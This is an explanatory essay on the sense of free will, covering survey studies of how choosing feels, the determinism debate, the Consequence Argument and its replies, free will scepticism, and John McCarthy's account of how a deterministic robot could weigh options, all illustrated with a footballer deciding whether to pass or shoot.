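# What the sense of free will is for, and whether artificial agents could need one

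## What the sense of free will is

The sense of free will is an agent's experience that it could take any of several actions and that it determines which one it takes. Philosophers have mostly treated this experience as evidence in the debate over whether people have free will. But it also has causes and effects, so psychologists and biologists can ask what difference it makes to an agent, however that debate is resolved.

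A footballer receives the ball at the edge of the penalty area. A teammate is running clear on her left, and there is a gap beside the goalkeeper. She passes, but a defender intercepts the ball, and as she walks back she thinks, "I could have shot."

A footballer with the ball at her feet feels that she could either pass or shoot. This is the experience of open options. When she passes, she feels that she is the one doing it. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own action and its effects. Afterwards, she may think that she could have shot instead, which is a judgement about the past. It leads naturally to counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different, such as that she might have scored had she shot.

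The experience of open options seems to be very common. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, asked people online to imagine steering a sled towards a fork in a snowy path, and to rate how far they agreed that it felt as if they could go either left or right. Of the 33 who finished, 31 agreed. In later versions people made real choices, such as which of two charities would get fifty cents of the researchers' money, and between 86 and 94 per cent agreed. People recognised the description, but the researchers supplied the wording, so it is less clear whether people would have come up with it themselves.

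People can work out afterwards that they had an alternative, even if they didn't feel they had one at the time. For example, a player who passed the ball by reflex, without feeling that there was any other option, can still realise later that a shot was possible.

The sense of agency has parts too. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides it by what a person feels in control of: the decision, the bodily movement or the outcome. The footballer may feel that she chose to pass and that her foot did what she wanted, yet blame the interception on a bad bounce. The feeling of control over the decision matters most for the sense of free will, but researchers have measured it least. Most experiments concern outcomes, such as a tone that follows a button press. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* separates the immediate feeling of control during an action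 from the explicit judgement afterwards that one was its author. Beliefs and context influence the judgement.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

"She was free to shoot", "she was considering a shot", "she felt free to shoot" and "people have free will" are claims about different things, and researchers need different methods to test them.

The capacity to choose is the ability to find options, weigh them and act on the result. Performance tests measure this ability, and their scores do not depend on how the choosing felt. In the decision-making test in *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?*, for instance, soccer players and coaches differed in how many options they generated, but not significantly in the quality of their final choices.

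The internal representation of choosing is whatever inside the agent stands for the alternatives while the choice is under way. *Cognition in elite soccer players* (Habekost, Ovesen and Madsen, 2024) offers a model that fits the footballer closely. In this model, her reading of the situation activates only a few responses, say the pass and the shot, in separate groups of neurons in the motor areas of her brain. These groups excite and inhibit one another, in patterns shaped by years of training, until one response wins. Most of this happens without awareness, because the game is so fast. Afterwards her brain compares the result with what she expected, and the larger the difference, the more her tendency to pass in such situations changes. The idea that responses compete comes from a general theory in neuroscience, the affordance competition hypothesis, and Habekost and colleagues did not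 observe this competition in players. If the model is right, her brain may have represented the shot without her noticing that she was considering it.

Recordings from rats give more direct evidence. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, fire in patterns that correspond to alternative places ahead of the moving animal, sometimes for no more than about 125 milliseconds, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*. This does not show that the rat feels its options are open. Redshaw and Ganea (2022), in *Thinking about possibilities*, point out that an animal could represent two possibilities in this way without being aware of either. They describe a similar puzzle in children. Pupil measurements suggest that 14-month-old infants already represent two mutually exclusive possibilities, yet children under four struggle to prepare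 for both. Children begin to reason about how the present would be different if a past event had turned out differently only at about four to six, and this is the kind of reasoning behind "I could have shot". Researchers disagree about whether younger children lack the concept or only the ability to plan with it.

Almost all the evidence about the conscious experience comes from what people report, as in the sled study. Some of the best-known experiments on free will measure something narrower. In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had people flex a wrist or finger whenever they liked and use a fast clock to note when they first felt the wish to move, so what they reported was a time. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people in such experiments don't weigh reasons, and that the experiments leave out what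 the experience was like, including whether the person felt that alternatives were open or felt like the source of the movement.

Belief in free will is a general opinion about people, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. *Measuring beliefs about free will* (Solum and Stephenson, 2026) reviews one of these, the 29-item Free Will Inventory, in which respondents rate statements such as "People always have the ability to do otherwise" on a seven-point scale. A footballer who rejected free will on philosophical grounds would score low, but could still feel during a match that she could choose whether to shoot. High scores are ambiguous too, because two people can endorse the same statement but mean different things by free will. When asked to define it, people commonly describe choosing in line with their desires and without coercion, and seldom mention souls or the laws of nature.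 Other studies describe an imaginary world in which earlier events fix every choice, and ask whether a character in it acts freely. These studies measure judgments about someone else, so they don't measure the respondent's own experience of choosing either.

Some authors use "free will" to mean the capacity. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) recasts free will as six capacities for control, including generating alternatives and keeping to commitments over time, and proposes them as a checklist for both animals and machines. One of the six, "experiential ownership", means attributing actions and outcomes to oneself. A machine might do this in the sense of correctly tracking what it caused, but whether it felt anything would remain an open question.

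### Determinism, fatalism and predictability

Whether the footballer's feeling is accurate may depend on whether determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. More exactly, it is the thesis that a complete description of the world at some past moment, together with the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens later.

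If so, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature already implied that she would pass. P has to cover the whole world, not only her surroundings, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, something from far away can always arrive and affect what happens. The light of a star, for example, might keep somebody standing outside a little longer. Nobody has settled whether determinism is true, and people disagree about whether anyone could.

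By this definition, F must happen given P and L, but it need not have happened given a different past. If she had seen the goalkeeper slip, the same laws could have led to a shot. Fatalism is the idea that an outcome comes whatever one does. If the attack was fated to fail, it would have failed whether she passed or shot. Under determinism, the outcome can depend on her choice, because that choice is one of the steps by which the earlier state of the world leads to the later one.

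Predictability, unlike determinism, concerns what somebody could know. The two have been hard to keep apart since the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position, and could therefore know the whole future as well as the past. No reasoner inside the world could do that. A ball that hits the post may obey exact laws, even if whether it goes in depends on a difference in angle too small for anyone to measure. And a striker who sends nine penalties in ten to the left is easy to predict whether or not determinism is true.

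Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, asked undergraduates what they meant when they thought, after a hard decision, "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds picked the answer that something would have had to be different, such as another consideration coming to mind. About a third meant that they could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same. If the footballer thinks she could have shot, and means it as most of the students did, her thought is roughly "I would have shot if I had seen the gap sooner", which can be true even if determinism is true. If she means that she could have shot with every detail of the past unchanged, including her brain, determinism makes the thought false.

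Deery and colleagues objected that these students were remembering difficult decisions, and might never have felt at the time that they could go either way. They instead started with a choice the participants were currently facing, explained determinism under the neutral name "causal completeness", and asked whether the feeling of being able to go either way would be mistaken if causal completeness were true. In later versions they asked whether the person could really have chosen differently. Average answers ranged from 4.93 to 5.85 on a seven-point scale, leaning towards a conflict with determinism.

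That result depends on the participants having understood determinism. Deery and colleagues checked this with two true-or-false questions. One, meant to catch fatalism, asked whether a volcano would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused the eruption. Participants who got it wrong received an explanation and a second try, after which fewer than 3 per cent of all participants still got it wrong. But someone guessing at random, with two tries at each question, would pass both more than half the time. In a later study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, which *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* discusses, people first passed a simple comprehension test and then rated subtler statements. About 95 per cent of those who saw statements expressing fatalism agreed with at least one. It is also possible that only some people experience their options in a way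 that determinism would contradict. For now it is unsettled what would have to be false for the feeling to count as an illusion.

### What "for" can mean

Asking what the feeling is for can mean asking about its history or its effects today. A trait's evolved function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For example, animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A trait's present causal role is whatever it now contributes to the working of the system it belongs to, regardless of its origin. A trait may also be a by-product with no use of its own, like the thump of the heart, which exists because pumping was useful.

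A trait's current use is a poor guide to why it evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) uses the example of noses holding up glasses to distinguish functions from lucky accidents. Traits also change function over time. Feathers may have spread because they helped in courtship displays, then kept animals warm, and only later served for flight. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called such changes exaptation. The term also covers features, such as by-products, that selection never favoured but that later became useful.

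The footballer may feel that the pass and the shot are both open because feeling that way about their own options helped her ancestors leave more offspring. Or the feeling may help her now, for example by making her think again about the shot she did not take, so that she looks for the gap next time. Or the feeling may be a by-product, like the thump, of her brain comparing actions, and only the comparing helps. These accounts need different evidence. An experiment in which people who feel freer try harder would support the view that the feeling has an effect now, but it would not show how the feeling evolved. Being able to choose between passing and shooting plainly helps a footballer, but feeling able to choose may add nothing to that benefit.

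A feeling can be accurate without being useful, and useful without being accurate. Thirst in a dehydrated walker is both. A passenger in a falling aeroplane who feels that she is in danger is right, but the feeling does not help her. Fear of a harmless snake is mistaken, but people who fear every snake they meet are bitten less often. Pain that seems to come from an amputated foot is neither accurate nor useful. The sense of free will could fall into any of these four categories. Even if a proof of determinism showed that the feeling was false, the feeling could still be useful. Similarly, showing that it improves people's decisions would not show that anyone is free.

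For machines too, whether they could have a sense of free will is a separate question from whether they would benefit from it. A robot footballer might compute a score for passing and a score for shooting, pass, lose the ball, and lower its estimate of passes like that one. Such a robot represents its options and has some capacity to choose, but that leaves open whether it could have the same sense of free will as the woman who thinks "I could have shot", and how anyone would tell. Natural selection did not build the robot, so the sense could not have an evolved function in it, but it could have a present causal role, as a piston does in an engine. The robot might have the sense and play no better for it, or it might get the whole benefit from representing its options without feeling anything.

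## The main positions on free will and determinism

Compatibilists think that the footballer could have been free to shoot even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree. Libertarians (the term here is unrelated to the political doctrine) are incompatibilists who hold that people do have free will, so determinism must be false. Free will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame or praise, and many of them think this would be so even if determinism were false. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will.

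### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for incompatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argued that nobody has any say over what the world was like before there were people, or over what the laws of nature are. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from those two things, so nobody has any say over what they do either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out the formal version step by step. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and F the statement that the footballer passes. "□p" means that p is logically necessary. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Van Inwagen's rule Alpha is that □p implies Np, since nobody has a choice about a logical truth. His rule Beta is that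 Np and N(if p then q) together imply Nq.

1. □(if P and L, then F). This is what determinism means.
2. □(if P, then if L, then F). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(if P, then if L, then F). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(if L, then F). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NF. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

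F could be any true statement about what anyone does, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody with a choice about anything.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta, though the rule seems safe in some cases. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life ends. In the counterexample, a woman had a fair coin in her pocket and never tossed it. She had no choice about the coin's not landing heads, because she had no way of making it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that she had no choice about the coin's landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it.

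Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined N, so that Np means that p is true and nobody can do anything that *might* make p false. Tossing the coin might make it land heads, so the counterexample no longer works. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed another repair. They start from the premise that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and use a weaker rule: if nobody has a choice about p, and p logically guarantees q, then nobody has a choice about q. The coin therefore gives compatibilists little lasting help, and they still need to address the past, the laws, or what it is to have a choice.

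### Compatibilist replies

David Lewis asked what would have been different if someone in a deterministic world had acted otherwise. If the footballer had shot, either the past or the laws of nature would have had to be different, which makes it sound as if she would need a magical power over one or the other. Lewis thought this confused two abilities. One is the ability to break a law of nature, which nobody has. The other is the ability to do something, such as shoot, that she would have done only if the laws had been very slightly different just beforehand. She needs only the second ability to be free to shoot.

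Other compatibilists keep the laws exactly as they are and accept that, had she shot, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. Cyr and Gilley (2025) point out in *No Easy Compatibilism* that both replies conflict with how most people think of the past and the laws, which is as limits on what they can do. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael tries to reduce this conflict by questioning what laws are. Evans (2024) explains in *Architects of Our Own Experience* that, on Ismael's view, laws are patterns in what happens, which people's actions help to make up, rather than "iron rails" along which people have to run.

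An older reply reads "she could have shot" as "she would have shot if she had tried", which can be true even if determinism is true. This conditional reading also blocks the Consequence Argument, because it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Nobody who tried to change the past or the laws of nature would succeed, but the footballer would have shot if she had tried. Kenny's *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind* describes the idea of freedom behind this reply, once called liberty of spontaneity, in which acting freely means doing something because one wants to. The opposite of this freedom is compulsion, and an action can have causes without being compelled.

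The standard objection is that some people cannot try. For example, a player might panic so badly at the thought of shooting, since a bad injury, that she can never bring herself to attempt it. By the conditional reading she can shoot, because the ball would fly towards the goal if she tried. But she plainly can't in the sense that matters when her teammates ask why she didn't. Some recent compatibilists instead say that she can shoot if she is generally disposed to succeed when she tries in suitable conditions. The philosopher Christian List objects to both readings. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), he gives the example of a pianist who usually plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. The pianist still has the general ability to play it, but that does not mean she could have played better that day.

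In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done anything else. Suppose a coach has secretly put a device in the footballer's brain. If it detects that she is about to decide to shoot, it will make her decide to pass. She decides to pass for her own reasons, so the device does nothing. She could not have decided otherwise, yet the pass seems to be as much her doing as if the device had never been there.

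Kenny uses a much older example in which a man stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that the door is locked. That man could still have decided to leave, whereas Frankfurt's device prevents even that decision.

Incompatibilists reply by asking how the device can predict what she is about to decide. If some earlier sign in her brain guarantees the decision, then her decision was determined, and incompatibilists deny that people are responsible for determined decisions. If the sign does not guarantee it, she might still have decided to shoot before the device could react. Defenders of Frankfurt have designed more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

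Frankfurt's case also shows how one part of the sense of free will could be mistaken while another is accurate. Before she passes, the footballer feels that she could decide either way, but the device rules that out. She also feels that she is the one who decides to pass, and she seems to be right about that.

Compatibilists who think alternatives don't matter need to say what does. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed responsiveness to reasons. Their condition is that an agent using the same process that actually produced the action would, in other circumstances, have recognised good reasons to act differently and acted on at least some of them. The footballer's pass meets this condition if, for instance, she would have shot had her teammate been offside. The panicking player's pass does not, because she would have passed even in front of an empty goal in the last minute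 of a cup final. Fischer and Ravizza ignore the device because it played no part in producing the pass. A deterministic process can meet their condition, since it can give different results in different circumstances. They also require the process to be the agent's own, and sceptics attack this requirement.

### Options at the level of agents

List thinks that free will without alternatives is a weakened form of free will. He discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Daniel Dennett accepted that Luther could not have done otherwise and still thought he was free. In List's view, Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List wants to show that such alternatives are real even if physics is deterministic. He calls this position "compatibilist libertarianism"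 in *Free will, determinism, and chance*.

A toy world with four physical states, adapted from Cyr and Gilley, shows how this is meant to work. It starts in state 1 or state 2. By its laws, state 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4.

| Physical state now | What the agent is doing now | Physical state a second later | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighing a pass and a shot | 3 | Passes |
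| 2 | Weighing a pass and a shot | 4 | Shoots |

Each physical state can lead to only one outcome. But states 1 and 2 might differ only in the positions of a few molecules, which don't affect what the footballer sees, believes or wants. A psychologist would count them as one state, and would find that it can lead to either a pass or a shot.

List defines something as possible at a given moment if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual history up to that moment. Suppose the world is in state 1. If we describe the actual history in full physical detail, only one history matches it, and in that history she passes. If we describe it in terms of agents, two histories match, and in one of them she shoots. So the shot is physically impossible but possible for her as an agent.

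The obvious objection is that grouping the states only hides information. The world was in state 1, and anyone who knew that would have known she was going to pass. Cyr and Gilley compare her to a video game player who believes two outcomes are possible until she learns that the code is in a state that can produce only one. If we can't predict the outcome from psychology, they argue, that is a limit on what we can learn from psychology, and it doesn't give the player a second option. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model. He starts from assumptions he thinks List is committed to and derives that physical determinism does rule out alternatives for agents.

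List replies that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject need. Economists and psychologists explain choices by starting from a set of options, and adding or removing an option can change what they predict, even if nobody would have picked that option. He therefore thinks options are as real as the electrons in physicists' theories. He also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", in which the word always means "can, in view of certain facts". A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the transport available, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle.

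Cyr and Gilley reply that the two levels are too closely connected for List's argument to work. If nobody has a choice about whether the world will be in state 3, and state 3 guarantees a pass, then nobody has a choice about the pass. They conclude that List must stop holding some facts about the past or the laws of nature fixed, as earlier compatibilists did, and must give a reason for doing so.

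We can't settle this with the toy world, because the same grouping works for things that make no choices. A roulette wheel's future branches too if we describe the wheel only by what a gambler can see. List also needs the claim that explanations of human behaviour require options that are really open. Cyr and Gilley think these explanations require only options that are open as far as anyone can tell. List considers that reading more complicated and less faithful to the theories, but it wouldn't change the theories' predictions, so it is hard to see what evidence could decide between the two readings.

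He accepts, however, that people would not have free will in his sense if psychologists found deterministic psychological laws, by which a person's psychological state and surroundings fixed each choice. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in how people behave.

### Libertarianism and the problem of luck

Libertarians accept the conclusion of the Consequence Argument and reject determinism. Physics may allow this, since quantum mechanics is indeterministic on its standard interpretations, though not on all of them. Scientists disagree about whether quantum chance ever affects human decisions. It is harder for libertarians to explain how indeterminism would give anyone more control.

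Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, illustrated the difficulty by supposing that God rewinds the world to the moment before the footballer's choice and lets it run again a thousand times. If nothing determines her choice, she might pass in 600 of the replays and shoot in 400. Her character, reasons and view of the pitch are the same every time, so whether she passes or shoots seems to be a matter of luck.

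Robert Kane argues that reasons can cause a choice without making it inevitable. He imagines a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that she is trying to do each, and that the conflict stirs up activity in her brain that leaves the outcome undetermined. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. He compares her to a man who tries to smash a glass table. If the table breaks, the man is responsible, even if it was a matter of chance whether it would. Only some choices need to be undetermined in this way, because those choices shape the character from which later actions follow.

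This helps explain why an undetermined choice can still be the woman's own, but it doesn't explain why one effort won and the other lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her reasons have causes too, whether or not those causes made them inevitable, and that if we trace the causes back far enough, we reach events she had no control over. So she is still not the ultimate source of her choice.

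Some libertarians, including Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor, have therefore argued that the agent herself causes her choice. On this view, when a woman breaks a window with a rock, her throw causes the window to break, and her choice causes the throw. But she, rather than any earlier event, causes the choice, and nothing causes her to do so. Critics find it hard to understand how a person, rather than some change in that person, could cause something. It is also unclear whether this view deals with luck, since in the thousand replays the same woman with the same powers would sometimes cause one choice and sometimes the other.

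The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in *Free Agents* (2023), defends a version that needs no special kind of cause. He argues that physical processes in the brain are partly random, so the low-level physics does not settle what an animal will do. This leaves room for the organisation of the whole animal, including its goals and what it has learned, to settle it. Potter (2025) develops the idea in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised. Potter argues that modern physics does not support the view that the past fixes our choices. He uses neuroscience, psychology and decision theory to build a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically open to the agent and she has enough control over which one she takes. He considers five versions of the luck objection and concludes that such choices are neither predetermined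 nor lucky. He also holds that control comes in degrees, so someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed a family has less control than someone who steals it for fun.

An account like this can explain why the footballer's choice is far from random. She passes or shoots in every replay, and never picks up the ball or sits down. The luck objection is strongest when her reasons leave only two options, which she finds about equally good. People are also most likely to feel that they could go either way in choices like these.

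### Free will scepticism

Derk Pereboom's main argument against compatibilism uses four versions of a story in which a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists secretly intervene in Plum's brain just before he acts, so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In all four he acts on his own desires and responds to reasons, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for moral responsibility. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first case. He sees no difference between any case and the next that could change this, so he concludes that Plum is not to blame in the fourth case either.

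Some compatibilists look for such a difference. They might say that in the first case the neuroscientists interrupt Plum's own thinking. That reply works less well against the second case, in which he has reasoned the same way all his life. Michael McKenna prefers to start from the ordinary Plum, who is not obviously blameless. If the cases really are alike, the manipulated Plum is not obviously blameless either. So the argument is most persuasive to people who are already sure that Plum is blameless in the first case and unsure about the last.

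Pereboom does not think indeterminism would make us free, because an undetermined choice would be a matter of luck. He allows that an agent who caused her own choices in the way Chisholm and O'Connor describe would be free, but thinks our best science gives us little reason to believe such agents exist. He is sceptical only about blame and praise that people deserve simply for what they have done. He does not object to correcting people, or protecting others from them, for the sake of the future effects.

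Galen Strawson argues that no one can be ultimately responsible for what they do, whether or not determinism is true. People do what they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, the footballer would have to be responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that led her to act. For that, she would need to have chosen to be that way. But she would have made that choice because of the way she was then, and she would have to be responsible for that as well. The regress could end only if she had created herself from nothing, which is impossible.

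Few philosophers think that people create themselves, and Strawson's critics question why responsibility should require it. List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that when a judge asks whether someone signed a contract freely, the judge is not asking whether that person controlled everything that formed their character. Strawson can accept this about contracts, because he is arguing against a deeper kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it fair to punish someone in hell. He thinks many people believe they have this kind of responsibility.

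In *Determined* (2023), the Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky argues against free will by tracing an action back through the brain activity of the previous seconds, the hormones of the previous hours, and then childhood, genes and culture. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron whose activity was independent of all these causes. Nobody can, but compatibilists don't claim that free will requires one. The biology is evidence against the idea that people act independently of prior causes, but Sapolsky needs a philosophical argument such as Pereboom's to show that a choice with causes is unfree.

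### Whether the feeling is accurate

Several libertarians have treated the sense of free will as evidence for their view. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, collect examples from both sides. John Searle wrote that, when we act, we sense that we could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". O'Connor reports a similar experience and argues that we should trust it unless we have strong reasons not to. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, reported that when he imagined having chosen to commit a murder, he always imagined that he had wanted to commit it more than he was horrified by it.

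Kenny doubts that any experience could settle the matter. To feel that nothing determined her choice, the footballer would have to feel the absence of any law connecting it with her past, and it is hard to see what that would be like. Terence Horgan, whose work Deery and Nahmias discuss, similarly distinguishes between not experiencing a choice as determined and experiencing it as *not* determined. The difference is like that between not seeing the back of a house and seeing that the house has no back. Horgan thinks that people who report a libertarian experience are confusing the two experiences of choice.

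Psychologists can at least collect people's reports. In a survey by Nahmias and colleagues, about two-thirds of the students sided with Mill. Deery and colleagues first taught people what determinism is, and got the opposite result for all six choices below. An average above 4 means that answers leaned towards a conflict with determinism.

| What people considered | Number who answered | Average |
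|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride, at the fork | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined sled ride, years later | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined choice between two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real choice between two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real choice between a tree charity and a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice between two buttons, one of which paid five cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which of those buttons paid | 38 | 2.66 |

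It made no significant difference whether people looked back on a choice or were about to make it, whether the choice was real, or whether it had moral weight. The last row checks whether participants were simply agreeing with whatever they read. People who had agreed that they did not know which button paid rated the statement that, if determinism were true, they had known all along. Most disagreed, so they were not simply agreeing. The researchers asked about uncertainty over which button paid, but not about people's uncertainty over which button they would choose, which is a more likely source of the feeling that either choice is open.

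The training may have pushed people towards seeing a conflict. It taught them that, if determinism is true, each decision "had to happen", and the charity and button studies then asked them to rate the statement that they couldn't really have chosen differently. Someone could agree just by repeating the lesson. Deery and colleagues point out that people still leaned towards a conflict in the sled study, which instead asked whether there was something mistaken about how the decision felt. However, the version about the feeling itself produced the lowest average of the six choices. Confusion about determinism doesn't seem to explain the result either. In two of the groups, people who needed correction during the training saw less of a conflict than people who got everything right the first time, although in one of these groups the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

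The two sets of studies also asked different questions, and only those of Deery and colleagues involved a theory that participants had just learned. People might have no view about determinism until someone asks, and their answer might then depend on how the question is asked. Deery and Nahmias, who were on opposite sides of the original dispute, jointly conclude that the evidence so far "appears to cut both ways".

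For a libertarian, then, the footballer's feeling that she could pass or shoot with everything else the same can be fully accurate. A compatibilist who agrees with Mill or Horgan can also call the feeling accurate, because on their view it is consistent with determinism. List can say that both options really are open to her as an agent.

Compatibilists who accept that the feeling of free will conflicts with determinism can still call it partly accurate. Oisín Deery compares it to seeing colours. An apple looks as if redness were a simple quality spread over its skin, but physicists find no such quality. We still distinguish between seeing a red apple and hallucinating one, because something about real apples normally causes the experience. Similarly, something real, such as the ability to choose among options, normally causes the experience that those options are open. If that ability is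 present, the experience is accurate by the ordinary standard, even if it falls short of the ideal one.

Sceptics say that the feeling is an illusion if it presents the footballer as the ultimate source of her choice. Deery and Nahmias note that if it also presents her options as undetermined, and determinism is true, people are under an illusion for almost all of their waking lives. But even a sceptic can agree that she considered a shot, preferred the pass, and would have kicked the ball elsewhere if she had preferred the shot. Insofar as her feeling is about those things, it is accurate on all of these views.

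## The view that feeling free comes from weighing options

A footballer who chooses to pass rather than shoot has to represent both options, including the one she won't take. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that a deterministic agent can choose by comparing the consequences of several actions. To compare them, it needs a theory of its situation that allows several actions and leaves open which one it will take. McCarthy called this using a non-deterministic theory "as a computational device". In his view, the sensation of free will arises because the agent can introspect the stage at which it has identified its options.

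McCarthy's explanation requires only that the agent's theory of the world include several options. Unlike List, he does not require those options to be real, so the feeling of freedom could arise even in a world with only one possible future.

An agent that reacts directly to its situation does not have free will in McCarthy's sense. He doubted that a frog compares catching a fly with letting it go. He thought that almost no animal behaviour involves such comparisons, and that people often practise a skill so that they can stop making them. On this definition, a player who passes by reflex has no free will about that pass, even if she did when she was learning the game. McCarthy called his theory "simple" because it leaves out praise, blame and the agent's knowledge that it has a choice.

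### The footballer's choice in McCarthy's notation

McCarthy wrote his theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows action a in situation s. Prefers(x, s1, s2) means that agent x prefers situation s1 to situation s2, and Occurs(e, s) means that event e happens in situation s. With the notation slightly simplified, he needs two rules:

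- **Doing:** Occurs(Does(x, Choose(x, a1, a2, s)), s). The agent does whichever action it chooses.
- **Choosing:** Choose(x, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(x, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and otherwise a2.

McCarthy's own example is "greedy John", who can end up with either one million dollars or two, and prefers more. The footballer's case works the same way. Let S0 be her situation at the edge of the penalty area, and suppose she thinks a pass gives her team a 30 per cent chance of a goal and a shot 20 per cent.

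1. Result(Pass, S0) = S1. If she passes, her teammate has the ball near the goal.
2. Result(Shoot, S0) = S2. If she shoots, the ball is on its way towards the gap.
3. Chance(S1) = 0.3 and Chance(S2) = 0.2.
4. If Chance(s) > Chance(s′), then Prefers(Footballer, s, s′). She prefers whichever situation makes a goal more likely.
5. Prefers(Footballer, S1, S2). This follows from steps 3 and 4.
6. Choose(Footballer, Pass, Shoot, S0) = Pass. This follows from step 5 and the rule for choosing.
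7. Occurs(Does(Footballer, Pass), S0). This follows from step 6 and the rule for doing.

Steps 1 and 2 describe two futures and leave open which one happens. Her preference and the two rules then determine which one does. But she could not have reached step 7 in this way without step 2, which is about a shot that never took place.

A defender intercepted the ball, so S1 never came about. McCarthy allowed for this because he took Result(a, s) to be a rough description that the agent works out for itself and may get wrong. If she thought the pass and the shot equally good, McCarthy's rule for choosing would select the shot, only because it comes second in the list.

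Real agents have far more than two options, and usually discard the obviously bad ones before comparing the rest. McCarthy noticed that people say they could take a discarded option but "really can't".

### "I can, but I won't"

In an earlier paper, *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) argued that having choices is different from being aware of them. What an agent can achieve depends mainly on its place in the world. He remarked that East Germany took choices away from its citizens without affecting the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. To be aware of its choices, an agent also needs to represent what it can achieve, which requires more internal structure.

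McCarthy defined "can" by imagining that the signals an agent sends to the rest of the world were replaced with others. The agent can bring something about if some sequence of replacement signals would do it. Suppose three machines each start at 0. At every tick of a clock, machine 2 adds the signals from the other two to its own number, which never goes down. Machine 1's rule makes it send a 2 at the first tick, so machine 2 goes straight from 0 to 2 and is never at 1. But machine 1 can put machine 2 at 1, because sending a 1 would have done so. Machine 3 cannot, because the 2 from machine 1 arrives whatever machine 3 sends. Machine 1 can therefore do something it won't do, even though all three machines are deterministic.

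This is close to the conditional reading of "she could have shot", and it raises the same question about the player who panics. McCarthy replied that "can" has several useful senses, depending on where we make the cut. If we cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If we cut at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut where his decisions leave an imagined "organ of will", he can't dial a secret telephone number that he doesn't know. The panicking player can shoot in this last sense, but not in a narrower sense that takes her panic as given. If we kept narrowing, people could do only what they actually do, and "can" would have no use.

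A robot that decides by reasoning needs some such notion. Until it has finished, it has not worked out what it will do, so McCarthy thought it should treat as possible anything that its outputs could achieve. The footballer can represent her own case like this:

- Can(S1, S0) and Can(S2, S0). She can bring about either situation.
- S2 is worse than S1.
- An agent won't do something if it can bring about a better result by doing something else.
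- So ¬WillDo(Shoot, S0). She won't shoot.

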